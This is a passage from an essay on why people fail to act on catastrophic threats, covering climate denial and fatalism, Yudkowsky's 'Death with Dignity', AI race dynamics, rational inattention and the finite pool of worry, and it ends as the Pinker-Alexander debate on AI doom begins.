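Rhodes and Kulin (2026), in *Beyond denial*, asked 1,580 Americans about twelve arguments that excuse inaction without denying climate change, for instance that action would damage the economy or that technology will solve the problem later. In their ScheerPost summary, *The Most Dangerous Climate Argument Today Isn't Denial, It's Delay* (2026), they report that large parts of the public agreed with such arguments. Some people may have reached these views by thinking about costs, which an opinion survey can't distinguish from making excuses. None of these questionnaires can show a group of people letting a subject drop, which is what Norgaard went to Norway to see.

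### Inertia without denial

Norgaard's later work with the sociologist Robert Brulle relies less on the concept of denial. *Avoiding cultural trauma* (2019) describes climate change as a potential cultural trauma, a shock to a society's shared understanding of itself. Efforts to avoid the large social changes it would bring produce what Brulle and Norgaard call social inertia in individuals, institutions and society as a whole. They use the sociologist Pierre Bourdieu's ideas to connect the three levels.

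They developed the idea in an earlier paper with Randolph Haluza-DeLay. In the University of Oregon's *Simultaneous action needed to break cultural inertia in climate-change response*, Norgaard says people are used to their ways of acting and thinking, so "resistance to change is to be expected".

Inertia covers cases that the word "denial" fits badly. A party in Bygdaby may have left the climate off its agenda because it had never been there, without anyone at the meeting being afraid or looking away. But the more broadly inertia is defined, the harder it is to say what would count as evidence against it, since nearly any unchanged routine is an example. Brulle and Norgaard offer a framework for thinking about inaction, but they do not test its causes.

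### Objections to the Bygdaby study

Norgaard studied one town in one winter, and instead of choosing interviewees at random, she looked for people who knew local politics or history, expressed themselves well and got on with her. They may have been better informed and more worried than their neighbours. Science Norway's *One in four Norwegians do not believe that climate change is caused by humans* reports that 24% of Norwegians in a later six-country survey said that humans do not cause climate change. *Cool dudes in Norway* (2019) puts the share among conservative Norwegian men at 63%. Opinion may have shifted after 2001, and some residents may also have kept their doubts from a visiting environmental sociologist.

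One town is enough to refute the claim that people act once they know the facts, but it can't show how common the pattern is. Norgaard has looked for it elsewhere. She mentions follow-up work in the United States in University of Sydney's *Implicatory denial* (2017), and her publications, listed in University of Oregon's *Social organization of denial*, include a 2013 study with Barbara Sutton of how people in Argentina and the United States avoided knowing about human rights violations. *Tourists' climate change denial?* (2026) examines the same paradox through interviews with 30 tourists from Norway, which is among the highest emitters from flying. These studies make it unlikely that Bygdaby was an anomaly, though researchers who look for denial will tend to find it.

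Norgaard also takes the threat as given and opens her article by calling global warming the most serious environmental problem of the time. But the residents largely agreed with her, so even an observer who thought warming trivial could have noticed that their lives did not match their stated beliefs. In a review of the book, Harding (2015) distinguishes the residents, who had no wish to deceive others but many motives to deceive themselves, from right-wing politicians, whose "denial" might be more accurately described as scepticism.

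It is less clear what the residents should have done instead. The whole town, at nine tonnes of carbon dioxide per person, emitted less than a hundred-thousandth of the world total. Marit, a mother in her thirties, thought that many people told themselves they couldn't do anything about the problem anyway, and they were nearly right about their own emissions. But as voters, they could influence Norway's oil policy.

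Perhaps people were silent because they had more pressing concerns. In national surveys, the share of Norwegians who were "very much worried" about global warming fell from 40% in 1989 to under 10% in 2001. Norgaard thinks this needs explaining because the science was growing firmer over the same period. But the fall could equally mean that most people were only mildly concerned, and mildly concerned people don't talk about a subject much. Her interviewees often didn't mention global warming when she asked about the world's greatest challenges, much as Americans who worry about AI rarely name it to Gallup.

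The residents may instead have been polite. People keep money and religion out of dinner conversation without denying that either exists. Norgaard could answer that politeness is one way the silence works, and that it keeps a threat off the agenda whatever anyone's motive. That is fair about the effect, but it gives up the claim that people were protecting themselves. The best evidence for that claim is what some residents told her about fear and discouragement. She quotes several of them in the article but does not say how many of the 46 spoke this way.

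Utne Reader's *At What Levels Is Denial Really Holding Us Back?* reports that many social scientists attribute the lack of progress not to denial but to competition between countries, each of which wants growth or secure energy. This may well be why governments fail to agree on a price for carbon, but it doesn't explain why neighbours standing beside an unfrozen lake changed the subject. Free riding, in which people leave the sacrifices to others, doesn't explain this either. It gives a resident a reason to keep driving, but not to avoid talking, which is easy unless the community makes it awkward. The sociologist James Jasper, in his endorsement of Norgaard's book, calls free riding "hardly a sufficient answer" to the question of why people don't mobilize.

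Norgaard concedes, much as Witte did, that people seldom notice themselves avoiding a subject, and that she cannot prove that denial caused the inaction. Her evidence went beyond the inaction itself, since residents described pushing the subject away. She also used the word "denial" sympathetically, arguing that people who find a danger too disturbing to absorb are neither greedy nor inhumane. In a stricter test, researchers would ask residents in private how worried they were, then have one of them raise the subject at a meeting. The others would probably be bored if they were indifferent, but if they had been keeping silent together, some would be embarrassed or angry, and a few might be relieved.

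## Fatalism: accepting the threat and giving up

Fatalists accept the facts about a threat and what they mean, look for something that would help, and conclude that nothing will. They can talk about the threat at length without embarrassment. Doomism is fatalism about a catastrophe that the believer regards as nearly certain. From outside, fatalism resembles Cohen's implicatory denial, but an implicatory denier disregards what the threat requires of them, whereas a fatalist has thought about it and found no response that would work.

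People can become fatalistic about a threat by paying attention to it. *Distrust and reflexive impotence in the net zero transition* describes a panel of citizens who learned about and discussed the path to net zero carbon emissions, and who tended to become more pessimistic as they learned more. This may be because they distrusted the state and saw that nobody else could achieve net zero, but the researchers had too little survey data to test that explanation. The Polish interviewees in *A wise person plants a tree a day before the end* also grew hopeless as they learned about failed efforts to stop climate change, but they kept finding reasons for hope.

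Someone who avoids the subject would never get as far as accepting the threat and giving up. In *From eco-consciousness to apathy*, Lohani, Wei and colleagues (2025) asked 566 people how they manage their reactions to climate change. Answers expressing doom, the belief that the problem is too big and unavoidable for one's own efforts to matter, clustered separately from answers expressing withdrawal, such as avoiding information or seeking distraction. The same person can still score high on both, and in Janis and Mann's theory losing hope triggers the avoidance.

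### Three meanings of "it's too late"

Someone who says it is too late may mean that the catastrophe is certain, that their own efforts make no difference, or that nobody can stop the technology. Any of these can be true while the others are false.

Forecasts of catastrophe seldom mean that one will happen whatever anyone does, so trying to prevent one is seldom pointless. Ancient philosophers discussed an "idle argument" that a sick man need not call a doctor, since he is fated either to recover or to die. The Stoic Chrysippus answered that he may be fated to recover because he calls the doctor. Similarly, an estimate of a 95% chance of AI catastrophe already includes a guess about how hard people will try to stop it, so it can't show that trying is useless.

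Even when a catastrophe is certain, its size and timing can vary. *I have no future* (2025), an article on countering climate doomism, argues among other things that readers can still save much by limiting warming. Extinction cannot be made smaller in this way, but delaying it by ten years would give eight billion people a total of roughly 80 billion more years of life.

A citizen who thinks that nothing she does alone matters is close to right. This gives her little reason to act for the sake of the outcome, but it doesn't follow that a million people would also fail. The *Report on Climate and the American mind* gives results from *Climate Change in the American Mind* (2025), a survey that the George Mason University Center for Climate Change Communication ran with Yale. Of the 1,040 adults surveyed, 60% disagreed that it is already too late to do anything about global warming, and 55%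 disagreed that a single individual's actions make no difference. One person has almost no effect on the world's temperature, so many of the 55% were probably expressing a sense of duty more than an estimate.

If nobody can stop AI from being built, campaigning for a ban is a waste of time. But people might still influence who builds it, when, and with what precautions, so AI's inevitability would not make catastrophe inevitable.

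### What a 90% chance leaves to play for

Suppose there is a 90% chance that AI will kill all eight billion people, and that a campaign for a treaty could lower it to 89.9%. On average the campaign would save 0.1% of eight billion lives, or eight million. If 10,000 people worked on it, each would save an average of 800 lives. Lowering the chance from 10% to 9.9% would save just as many. A fatalist who concludes that a 90% risk makes acting pointless is looking at the size of the risk, but the value of acting depends on how much it lowers the risk.

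A better argument for fatalism is that a given increase in the chance of survival is harder to achieve when the odds are very bad. Suppose a good project doubles the odds of survival. At a 10% chance of survival the odds are 1 to 9, so doubling them gives 2 to 9, or a chance of about 18%.

| Chance of survival | After doubling the odds | Expected lives saved |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 66.7% | 1.3 billion |
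| 10% | 18.2% | 650 million |
| 1% | 1.98% | 78 million |
| 0.1% | 0.2% | 8 million |

Work of the same quality saves about 1/170 as many people at the bottom of the table as at the top, but that is still eight million people. If the chance of survival were one in a billion, it would save eight people. In that case, a malaria doctor who had taken up AI campaigning should return to treating malaria.

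The case for acting depends on the action working. Nobody can measure whether a campaign changes the chance of catastrophe by 0.1 percentage points or not at all, and some campaigns might make things worse, for instance by driving development into secret laboratories. If a treaty were as likely to raise the risk by 0.1 percentage points as to lower it by the same amount, its expected value would be zero however many lives were at stake. So high stakes don't justify an act unless a person has some reason to think it will help.

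### Fatalism about the climate

In Ipsos' *People and Climate Change* (2026), a survey of 23,704 adults in 31 countries, a quarter agreed that climate change is beyond our control and that it is too late to do anything about it, while 48% disagreed. Agreement ranged from 17% in Great Britain to 62% in India.

People may overestimate how common fatalism is. In *Are Canadians Climate Doomers?*, Ross describes a survey of 1,431 Canadians in 2025, soon after the environmentalist David Suzuki had declared the fight against climate change lost. Only 11 to 12% were doomers, but respondents estimated the figure at 42%.

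Expecting failure is also different from fatalism. In March, 69% of Democrats told Pew Research Center (2026) that the United States and other countries would not do enough about climate change. Yet 87% of Democrats in the same poll wanted more federal climate policy, according to Insurance Journal's *Americans Doubt Countries Will Do Enough to Tame Climate Change* (2026), so at least 56% of Democrats held both views.

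*The influence of fatalistic beliefs about climate change on behavioural change* (Mayer and Smith, 2019) used two surveys of more than 50,000 people in 48 countries. People who saw climate change as dangerous were more likely to change their behaviour and to be willing to pay to address it, while those who thought it unstoppable were less likely to do either. This is the broadest evidence that fatalism discourages action, but the surveys can't show whether the fatalism or the inaction came first. People who don't want to pay might believe that paying is useless because it is convenient to think so.

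In *Why do climate activists stay and why do they leave?*, Castiglione, Waltzer and colleagues (2026) study giving up more directly by interviewing people who had quit climate groups. Six of the 17 young Californians who had left named doomism as an obstacle to staying, compared with one of the 18 who were still active. Chance alone would produce a gap that large about one time in 25, and the researchers tracked 61 themes, so the difference is suggestive at most. Both groups mentioned burnout and competing responsibilities far more often than doomism, and those who stayed mentioned burnout more than those who left.

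Some people who expect the worst are more willing to act. The University at Buffalo's *Study links climate anxiety to social media use* (2025) describes a survey of 1,400 Americans in which belief that climate change will break down society was associated with support for radical action, such as sabotage or threatening chief executives. General distress about the climate was not. The researchers called the belief "climate doom", but it differs from fatalism because a person can expect society to collapse and still think that sabotage might prevent it.

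The climate scientist Michael Mann argues that doomism delays climate action. Polluters and oil states gain when the people most likely to campaign decide that the cause is hopeless, he says, so they have reason to encourage that feeling. Mayer and Smith's surveys and, more weakly, the Californian interviews fit his claim that hopelessness discourages people from acting. Neither study can show whether oil interests spread doomism on purpose, and Suzuki is an environmentalist whom Canadians broadly trust. Doomism could also benefit polluters and still be true. A better objection to it is that every fraction of a degree of warming adds to the damage.

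### "Death with Dignity"

On 1 April 2022 Eliezer Yudkowsky wrote that humanity was not going to work out how to make advanced AI behave as intended, and should aim to "die with dignity". He co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Californian non-profit that studies this problem. The title of his piece was partly an April Fools' joke, but the argument was serious.

Yudkowsky told readers to go on working, although his position sounds like doomism. He measured dignity by the logarithm of the odds that humanity survives, so every doubling of the odds earns the same amount. Raising the chance from 0.1% to 0.2% would earn about as much dignity as raising it from 10% to 18%, even though it saves far fewer lives on average. He thought humanity probably would not survive, but that people could always improve the odds a little and take satisfaction in that.

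Yudkowsky also warned that some desperate people adopt a doubtful plan and assume it will work, because otherwise everyone is dead anyway. He argued that people rarely stop at one such assumption, and that someone who makes five, each with a 20% chance of being true, is planning for a world that has about a one in 3,000 chance of being real. He was equally opposed to lying to keep others calm and to breaking ethical rules for schemes that would fail anyway. He admitted to working a little less hard himself after burning out.

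*MIRI's "Death with Dignity" in 60 seconds* presents the idea as a remedy for the common tendency to do nothing when no option has a decent chance of success, instead of choosing the option with the best chance. *Don't die with dignity; instead play to your outs* accepts the grim odds for the sake of argument but calls the slogan demotivating. It proposes "playing to your outs", a card player's phrase for choosing the moves that win if the right card turns up. *Success without dignity* rejects the odds, arguing that if developers manage to align AI of roughly human ability, the world will change so much that almost every outcome will be possible again.

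Climate activists use the term "active hope" for a similar idea, acting because it is right whether or not one expects to succeed. In the Californian interviews, half of those who stayed gave this as a reason for being active, but so did nine of the 17 who left. Active hope brought people in but apparently didn't keep them involved, which is a reason to doubt that dignity alone would sustain many AI campaigners.

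### The race that nobody can stop

Many people who think a catastrophe can be avoided still believe that the race towards it can't be stopped. A company that pauses loses ground to its rivals, and a country that restrains its companies loses ground to other countries. Yudkowsky himself argued in 2022 that if the more careful AI laboratories held back, a less careful one would destroy the world perhaps a year later.

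Suppose five companies each have an independent 20% chance of building a catastrophic system in a given year. The chance that at least one does so is 67%. If one company withdraws, the chance falls to 59%, though it would fall less if the company's engineers and investors moved to the other four. "Someone else will build it" is therefore mostly true, but withdrawing still reduces the risk. If all five stop, the chance is zero. No company can remove the danger alone, but that doesn't make a joint halt useless. Each company that carries on for fear of its rivals also gives them the same reason to continue, which makes "someone else will build it" more likely to come true.

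Whether a joint halt is possible is a political question. Nate Soares, MIRI's president, wants governments to treat artificial superintelligence at least as seriously as nuclear weapons, with treaties and if necessary force. Gioino (2026), in *Ex–Google engineer Nate Soares hasn't added to his 401(k) in a decade*, reports that Soares could imagine supporting air strikes on Canadian data centres if they had a real chance of producing superintelligence. The nuclear comparison is imperfect because the great powers limited their arsenals after building thousands of warheads, while under an AI treaty they would have to forgo the most powerful systems before anyone had one. But a government that thinks its own system might kill its own citizens has a reason to hold back even if it distrusts its rivals.

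### Living with a high estimate

Soares said on a podcast in October that he thinks humanity more likely than not has less than a decade left. He hasn't paid into his 401(k) retirement account for about ten years. But he also said, "I don't think it's inevitable", and that he does everything he can to stop it.

Not saving for a pension is therefore poor evidence that someone has given up on the world. If Soares is right about the odds, a dollar saved for old age is worth less than half its usual value to him, which is a reason to save less, though perhaps not to stop. The Irish Times' *If AI has a '10% chance' of killing us all by 2030* (2026) raised the pension question with lower odds of catastrophe, noting that humanity had an almost 90% chance of lasting until then. At those odds a pension keeps about nine-tenths of its value, and hardly anyone's savings should change.

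Soares and Yudkowsky both think catastrophe is likely, and both campaign against it. In 2025 they published the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. In *A transcription of the TED talk by Eliezer Yudkowsky*, Yudkowsky says he has no realistic plan but asks the audience to act anyway. Their example shows that a very high estimate of the risk need not lead to inaction. We can learn little from it about how often such estimates do lead to inaction, because people who quietly despair do not write books or give interviews.

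The same problem affects *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026). Before an event at Harvard University, the audience's median estimate of the chance of extinction or severe disempowerment was about 50%, compared with 5% among AI researchers who answered a similar question in 2023. These people were at least engaged enough to attend. *Not the end of all value*, a first-hand account of the AI alignment community, describes others who decided that the subject wasn't for them and stopped engaging with it.

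*Apocalyptic views are surprisingly common among Americans* (Petrova, 2026) reports a larger survey, in which the psychologist Matthew Billet and colleagues asked 1,409 American adults how and when they thought the world would end. Nearly a third expected it in their lifetime. Each person then read about one of five kinds of risk, one of which included unregulated AI. Those who thought the end was near were more supportive of extreme action against the risk, such as martial law or spending a massive share of the national budget, while those who thought a divine force would cause the end were less supportive. People thus seem to hold back when they think the outcome is out of human hands, rather than because they think it is close. The results are correlations, however, and stating support in a survey is easier than acting, for example by going to a meeting.

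The Oregon Research Institute's project *The End of the World*, which began in May 2025, is meant to be the first systematic study of how people's views of human extinction relate to what they intend to do about it. Without such work, nobody knows what share of people who expect an AI catastrophe have given up.

### Despair and calm resignation

The campaign group PauseAI writes in *The difficult psychology of existential risk* that grasping the danger can feel like receiving a cancer diagnosis. People can stop fighting a threat without despairing. One patient with an incurable cancer might stop treatment, settle her affairs and enjoy the months she has left, while another might stop treatment, fall into despair and no longer answer the phone.

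For AI, the rest of a person's life can help distinguish calm resignation from despair. A calmly resigned person should still enjoy friends and work, perhaps with shorter plans, whereas despair tends to spread to things unrelated to AI. Researchers could also watch how people respond to good news. If governments signed a treaty that could plausibly work, a person who had reasoned her way to resignation should raise her estimate of the chance of survival and might start to help. A despairing person might dismiss the treaty, or believe in it but be too exhausted to act.

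A calm person may be resigned to the threat of AI or may never think about it. When a friend brings it up, a resigned person can discuss it, while an avoider changes the subject. Unpleasant feelings do not reliably predict what people do either. In *Fear motivates and dread stalls*, people who felt more fear supported climate policy more and those who felt more dread supported it less, but neither feeling predicted whether they took action.

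Fatalism can also be an excuse. The best evidence of this would come from questioning the same people before and after they are asked to give up money, time or a job. If they believed that something could be done until the request came, and then decided that nothing could, their hopelessness probably came from reluctance to make the sacrifice.

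## Rational reasons to pay no attention

Even people who feel no fear, guilt or despair can ignore a catastrophic threat, because learning about it would take time and change nothing they do. Economists use the term rational ignorance for not learning about an issue when the expected benefit doesn't justify the time, effort or money required. Rational inattention means dividing limited attention so that it goes where it improves decisions most. Both ideas are consistent with the textbook result that free information can't hurt, because even an article that costs nothing takes time to read.

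### A vote that decides nothing

The economist Anthony Downs argued in *An Economic Theory of Political Action in a Democracy* (1957) that most citizens would be irrational to study politics in order to vote well. Information is worth acquiring if the improvement in a decision is worth more than what a person gives up to get it, which is mostly time. But choosing the right party benefits a voter only if her vote decides the election, so she has to multiply the benefit by the tiny probability that it will.

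Suppose a voter thinks that one of two parties would lower the risk of everyone dying in an AI catastrophe by 0.1 percentage points, but doesn't know which. If she values her own life at $10 million, a win for the right party is worth $10,000 to her. An evening's reading would raise her chance of picking it from 50% to 60%, and her vote has a one in ten million chance of deciding the election. The reading is therefore worth a hundredth of a cent to her. Even if her life depended entirely on which party won, it would be worth only ten cents.

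Downs expected people to pick up a stream of "free" information from small talk, the newspaper at the barber's and the car radio. This could easily leave someone worried about AI without knowing much about it. He also listed four good reasons to learn more: enjoying the subject, expecting a very close election, wanting to persuade other voters, and lobbying the government. Campaigners for an AI treaty and lobbyists for AI companies therefore have good reason to read the technical reports. Persuading undecided voters takes money, so people who have it gain more influence than their own votes give them.

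Everyone would benefit from a well-informed electorate, but each voter gets that benefit whether or not she informs herself. In Downs's view, people usually solve this kind of problem by agreeing to let a central agency make everyone contribute. A government could not easily force citizens to study AI, but it can tax them and hire inspectors to study it for them.

### The price of attention

Downs's rule says when learning is worth the trouble. The economist Christopher Sims built a theory of how much people learn, and about what, when the information is all available but their capacity to absorb it is limited. Sims (2003), in *Implications of rational inattention*, borrowed his measure of information from the engineers who study communication channels. In the usual version of the theory, a person chooses what to learn so as to maximize

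expected payoff − λ × (information acquired).

Information here means the average fall in her uncertainty. Uncertainty is −Σ *p* ln *p*, summed over the possible states of the world and measured in nats. It is about 0.69 nats for a fair coin toss and about 0.33 nats for an event with a 10% chance. λ is the time and effort she needs to gain one nat of information.

Suppose a woman has to decide whether to prepare for a catastrophe. Her payoff is 1 if she ignores it and it never comes, *S* if she prepares and it does come, and 0 otherwise. λ is 0.5. If the catastrophe seems unlikely, she will usually ignore it, but she could look into it first.

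Maćkowiak, Matějka and Wiederholt (2021), in *Rational Inattention*, a review of the field, give a condition that shows when she won't bother. For each state, take the advantage of preparing over ignoring, divide it by λ, and raise *e* to that power. Then average the results using her own odds. If the average is no more than 1, she ignores the threat without looking into it. Here preparing is better by *S* in a catastrophe and worse by 1 otherwise, so with a probability *p* of catastrophe she looks into it only if

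*p* > (1 − e<sup>−1/λ</sup>) / (e<sup>*S*/λ</sup> − e<sup>−1/λ</sup>).

The same reasoning gives a higher threshold, above which she prepares without looking.

| Value of preparing correctly (*S*) | Ignores it without looking | Prepares without looking |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | below 97.7% | above 99.7% |
| 1 | below 11.9% | above 88.1% |
| 10 | below about two in a billion | above 86.5% |

Between the thresholds, she looks into the risk but seldom continues until she is certain. With *S* at 1 and a risk of 20%, reading until she is certain would take effort worth 0.25 and raise her average payoff by only 0.2. She does better to read just enough to move her estimate down to 12% or up to 88%, which takes effort worth 0.07 and raises her average payoff by 0.08.

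The formula includes what her own response can achieve but not the size of the threat. If she would also lose 1,000 in the catastrophe whatever she did, both payoffs would fall by 1,000 and the difference between them would stay the same. Someone who can do almost nothing will not look into a danger that she thinks is 90% likely. She may look like a fatalist to others but feel perfectly calm. An executive who can cancel a launch is closer to the bottom row, and should investigate even risks that sound absurdly unlikely.

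The figure of two in a billion needs some caution. Under Sims's measure, watching for an event that almost never happens takes very little attention, because a warning that hardly ever sounds conveys little information on average. This suits a smoke alarm, but news about AI arrives every day and takes effort to interpret. Suppose instead that looking into the subject takes a fixed effort of 0.1 and settles the question. The threshold is then 10% when *S* is 1 and 1% when *S* is 10, and a person with an *S* of 0.01 never looks. The threshold still falls as *S* rises, but the figures are far less extreme. Maćkowiak and colleagues think the theory fits repeated decisions best, since people can learn from experience what is worth knowing. People have no such experience of deciding how closely to follow a threat to human survival.

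New options can also change what people find worth knowing. Matějka and McKay, in *Rational Inattention to Discrete Choices*, describe a person who has two options, dislikes the odds on one, and takes the other without investigating. Adding a high-stakes third option makes investigating worthwhile, and what the person learns sometimes leads them to take the option they had dismissed. If a country held a referendum on an AI treaty, for example, some voters might read about AI to decide how to vote, then change jobs because of what they learned.

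### Counting other people's lives

Downs's voter counted only her own life, but suppose she values everyone else's just as much. Like the treaty campaign, the right party would save eight million lives on average, so her evening of reading is worth 0.08 lives, or $800,000 at her own valuation. If the evening costs her $50, reading is worthwhile as long as she gives a stranger's life at least 1/16,000 of the weight of her own.

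This reply from altruism is strong because, as an electorate grows, the chance of deciding the election falls but the number of people who benefit rises. In the two-state example, altruism raises *S* because a person who cares about others also counts what her response achieves for them. It also makes the size of the threat matter again, because influence over a disaster that would kill billions can achieve more than the same influence over one that would kill thousands.

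Her calculation assumes that the parties differ on AI. If they have the same policy, or if she can't tell which policy is safer after reading all evening, her evening achieves nothing. Many Americans agree with neither party on AI, so this is a real possibility. She could also donate the $50 instead, which would save 0.01 lives if a malaria charity can save a life for $5,000. That is less than the 0.08 lives the evening would save if it raised her chance of choosing correctly by ten points, but more than it would save if it raised that chance by only one point.

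Altruism therefore gives many people a reason to learn something about AI, but not necessarily to keep following it. The argument is also about what a caring person should do, and real voters may not weigh strangers' lives this way or do the multiplication.

### Beliefs that cost nothing

Downs's voters are ignorant, but they have no reason to be confident. Someone who has read nothing about AI should say that they don't know how dangerous it is, yet many people who have read very little hold firm opinions. The economist Bryan Caplan offered an explanation, "rational irrationality", in *The Myth of the Rational Voter* (2007). He argued that people enjoy some beliefs more than others, because the beliefs are comforting, flattering or shared by friends. A false belief about crossing the road can be fatal, but a false belief about politics does the believer almost no harm, since one vote changes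 so little. People therefore think carefully when a mistake would hurt them and otherwise believe what they like.

Caplan's idea of rational irrationality blurs the line between rational inattention and motivated reasoning. A man who finds the thought of extinction unpleasant may decide that the warnings are marketing. He reaches that conclusion because he wants it to be true, as in Kunda's account, and he doesn't check it because checking isn't worth the effort to him, as in Downs's. Oster's patients at risk of Huntington's disease are harder for Caplan to explain, because their hopeful beliefs have serious consequences for them.

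Caplan's theory applies to alarm too. People lose little more by believing in imminent doom than by dismissing it, and some may enjoy the drama or the company. If Caplan is right, confident opinions on either side are weak evidence when the people who hold them have nothing to lose by it. An engineer who may lose her shares if she concludes that her company is dangerous does have something to lose, but if the danger is real, the accurate belief is the one that puts her shares at risk, so we shouldn't expect that risk to make her more careful.

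### Thresholds for rare disasters

Many people who live with a risk of flood or earthquake don't insure against it, even at favourable prices. *Ignoring Disaster* (Kunreuther and Pauly, 2001) explains this by the cost of finding out how likely a loss is and what insurance costs. If looking into each peril costs a household $50 in time and worry, it will rationally skip any peril where it expects to gain less than that. The expected gain can be small for a rare disaster, even when the loss would be ruinous. The published version, *Neglecting Disaster* (Kunreuther and Pauly, 2004), calls this cost a threshold that may stop people from buying insurance.

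Laboratory evidence shows a similar pattern but doesn't settle the reason for it. In *Preference for Insuring against Probable Small Losses* (1977), people bought more insurance against fairly likely small losses than against unlikely large ones. The paper offers two possible explanations. People may not protect themselves against risks below some probability, or the pain of a loss may grow less than proportionately with its size, so that people would rather gamble on avoiding a large loss than insure against it.

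The effort of finding information can't explain some results. In one experiment that Kunreuther and Pauly describe, people read the probability of a fatal discharge from an imaginary chemical plant in New Jersey and then judged the plant's safety. Their judgments were the same whether that probability was one in 100,000, one in a million or one in ten million. They had been given the figures, so they had no need to search for them. In another experiment, many people offered nothing for insurance against a small loss, apparently treating a low probability as zero, while others offered much more than the expected loss.

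Kunreuther and Pauly call this attitude "it cannot happen to me". The National Science Foundation's *U.S. Still Plagued by Low Rates of Disaster Insurance Coverage* (1997) reports that, according to Kunreuther, the price of insurance and the perceived likelihood of disaster have little effect on most people's decisions. Interest in insurance rises after a severe flood or earthquake. Residents may reasonably conclude that the risk was higher than they thought, but more likely the disaster has made the danger easier to imagine.

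One proposed remedy is to bundle several risks into one policy, so that their combined probability passes the threshold below which people ignore a risk. American insurers began selling a single policy against tornadoes, explosions, riots and other perils in the 1930s, but few people wanted it until a hurricane hit New England in 1938. A voter might ignore AI, engineered pandemics and nuclear war one at a time but pay attention to a candidate who promised to prepare for all three. Bundling works best when the same response covers every risk, but a stockpile of vaccines would do nothing about a misaligned AI system.

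Companies and governments also neglect rare events. *Inattention to Rare Events* (Mackowiak and Wiederholt 2011) models people who have to plan for both an ordinary and an unusual state but have limited capacity to think. They divide their thinking so that the expected loss from bad decisions in each state, multiplied by that state's probability, is the same for both. If the unusual state is a hundredth as likely as the ordinary one, the expected loss from bad decisions is a hundred times greater when it occurs.

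They apply this to Tepco, the company that ran the Fukushima nuclear plant. Thinking about how to run a reactor efficiently on an ordinary day doesn't help when a tsunami has disabled the cooling system. An aide to Japan's prime minister described Tepco as "a company for stable times". Companies also prepare less when others don't prepare, because people punish a company less for failing when others are failing too. If this effect is strong enough, nobody thinks about the rare event at all. Part of their evidence is that at 14 of 15 leading American and European banks, the chief executive in 2010 had already been chief executive or a senior insider before Lehman Brothers collapsed in 2008.

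Maćkowiak and Wiederholt (2018) call these people "consciously unprepared" in *Lack of preparation for rare events*. Whether they should prepare more depends on how their actions affect one another's payoffs. In some cases of the 2011 model, a planner could not improve on their choices, so a law requiring nuclear companies to plan for earthquakes would not help. In others, the planner would want them to pay more attention to the rare event, or even less. But the planner counts only the welfare of the people deciding how much to prepare. If those people run AI companies, the planner leaves out the rest of the population, whose interest in preparation for a loss of control is the main reason for a law. According to the 2018 paper, limited liability gives owners even less reason to prepare, because they can't lose more than the company is worth.

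### Many threats, one evening

Attention to one danger leaves less for others. In 2006 the psychologist Elke Weber proposed the "finite pool of worry", the idea that as people worry more about one problem, they worry less about others. *There's been a shift in how we think about climate change* reports that the idea drew interest after the 2008 financial crisis. The COVID-19 pandemic provided a better test because it gave almost everyone a new worry at about the same time.

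Smirnov and Hsieh (2022), in *COVID-19, climate change, and the finite pool of worry*, studied Twitter from 2019 to 2021 and found that when COVID-19 cases and deaths were higher, people tweeted less about climate change, and their tweets about it expressed less fear and anger. This looks like worry about COVID-19 displacing worry about climate change, but the people tweeting about the climate during a wave of infections may not have been the same ones as before. Tweets are also a more direct measure of attention than of worry.

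Sisco, Constantino and colleagues (2023), in *Examining evidence for the Finite Pool of Worry*, measured attention and worry separately in six metropolitan areas in the United States, Italy and China. As attention to COVID-19 rose, attention to climate change fell, but worry about climate change did not. A British survey of the same 1,858 people in April 2019 and June 2020 also found little decline in concern about climate change, which respondents considered a bigger threat than the virus. *Finite pool of worry and emotions in climate change tweets during COVID-19*, a later analysis of nearly 24 million tweets, acknowledges that surveys seem to support a limited pool of attention more than a limited pool of worry.

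If AI works the same way, a war or a rise in prices could push it out of people's minds without making them less worried, and they would then tell pollsters that they fear extinction but vote on the cost of living. They would not necessarily be avoiding the subject. During the pandemic, people could protect themselves by wearing a mask or staying at home, so news about the virus was useful in a way that news about the climate was not. Journalists also changed what they covered, so people may have read less about the climate without deciding to.

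### When bad news is worth having

Under rational inattention, the unpleasantness of news doesn't matter in itself. People should pay more attention when information gets cheaper or when they gain influence, even if they expect the news to be bad. If dread is what keeps them away, cheaper information should make little difference, because the price was never the obstacle. More influence could even make them look away, if it means that the news would oblige them to do something. (The woman deciding on a medical test is an intermediate case, since she weighs her dread against how useful the result would be.)

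The two-state example suggests that, for people with little influence, raising *S* would matter more than making information cheaper. With *S* at 1, halving the price of information lowers the threshold from 12% to 1.8%. With *S* at 0.01, making information ten times cheaper lowers it only from 98% to 82%. AI models can now explain the arguments about AI risk to anyone who asks, which makes information much cheaper, but people with no influence would still have little use for it.

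Some of the evidence on attention fits this account. Maćkowiak and colleagues describe an experiment in which people who learned that recessions put their jobs at greater risk than they had thought became more eager to see an expert's forecast of a recession. In a survey of firms in New Zealand, managers who expected to change their prices soon had more accurate beliefs about the economy. Both groups could act on what they learned, for example by saving more or raising prices.

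Rational inattention can't easily explain how often some people check their bank accounts. Maćkowiak and colleagues suggest that a rationally inattentive person might read a bank balance more carefully if it is negative, to avoid high fees. But the customers in *The Ostrich in Us* logged in much less once they were overdrawn, even though logging in was no harder than before and the information was more useful.

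Some of the indifference to AI risk may not need either theory to explain it. Wiggins (2026), in *Why Doesn’t the Risk of AI Wiping Out Humanity Feel More Frightening?*, argues that people judge risks by the feelings they evoke. Nuclear power brings bombs and meltdowns to mind, whereas AI mostly makes daily life a little easier, so even a 10% chance of extinction feels abstract. He suggests that a long power cut or serious data breach caused by AI could change this. Rational inattention would predict a change only if such an event taught people something new about the danger or about what they could do. If people who already expected such failures also started following the subject, Wiggins's explanation would fit better.

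## Dismissing AI catastrophe on the arguments

Some people have paid close attention to the case for AI catastrophe and found it weak. They have no reason to campaign or change jobs, so we don't need fear, silence or despair to explain their inaction. Few of them think AI is harmless. In *AI Doomers Are Wrong, Says AI Veteran Jerry Kaplan* (Lehmann, 2026), Kaplan rejects the doomers' case but also discusses where he sees real risks.

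### The Pinker and Alexander letters

The best-known dispute of this kind began on 20 September 2026, when the blogger and psychiatrist Scott Alexander challenged the psychologist Steven Pinker to a public debate. Pinker had doubted AI doom since his book *Enlightenment Now* (2018). He declined the debate in *An Open Letter to Scott Alexander* (2026), saying that such debates reward zingers, and gave his objections in writing. He stood by his view that most doom scenarios are "preposterous". Alexander answered his objections in October in *An Open Letter To Steven Pinker On AI* (2026), and Pinker replied at length in November in *Will We All Go Together When We Go?* (2026).

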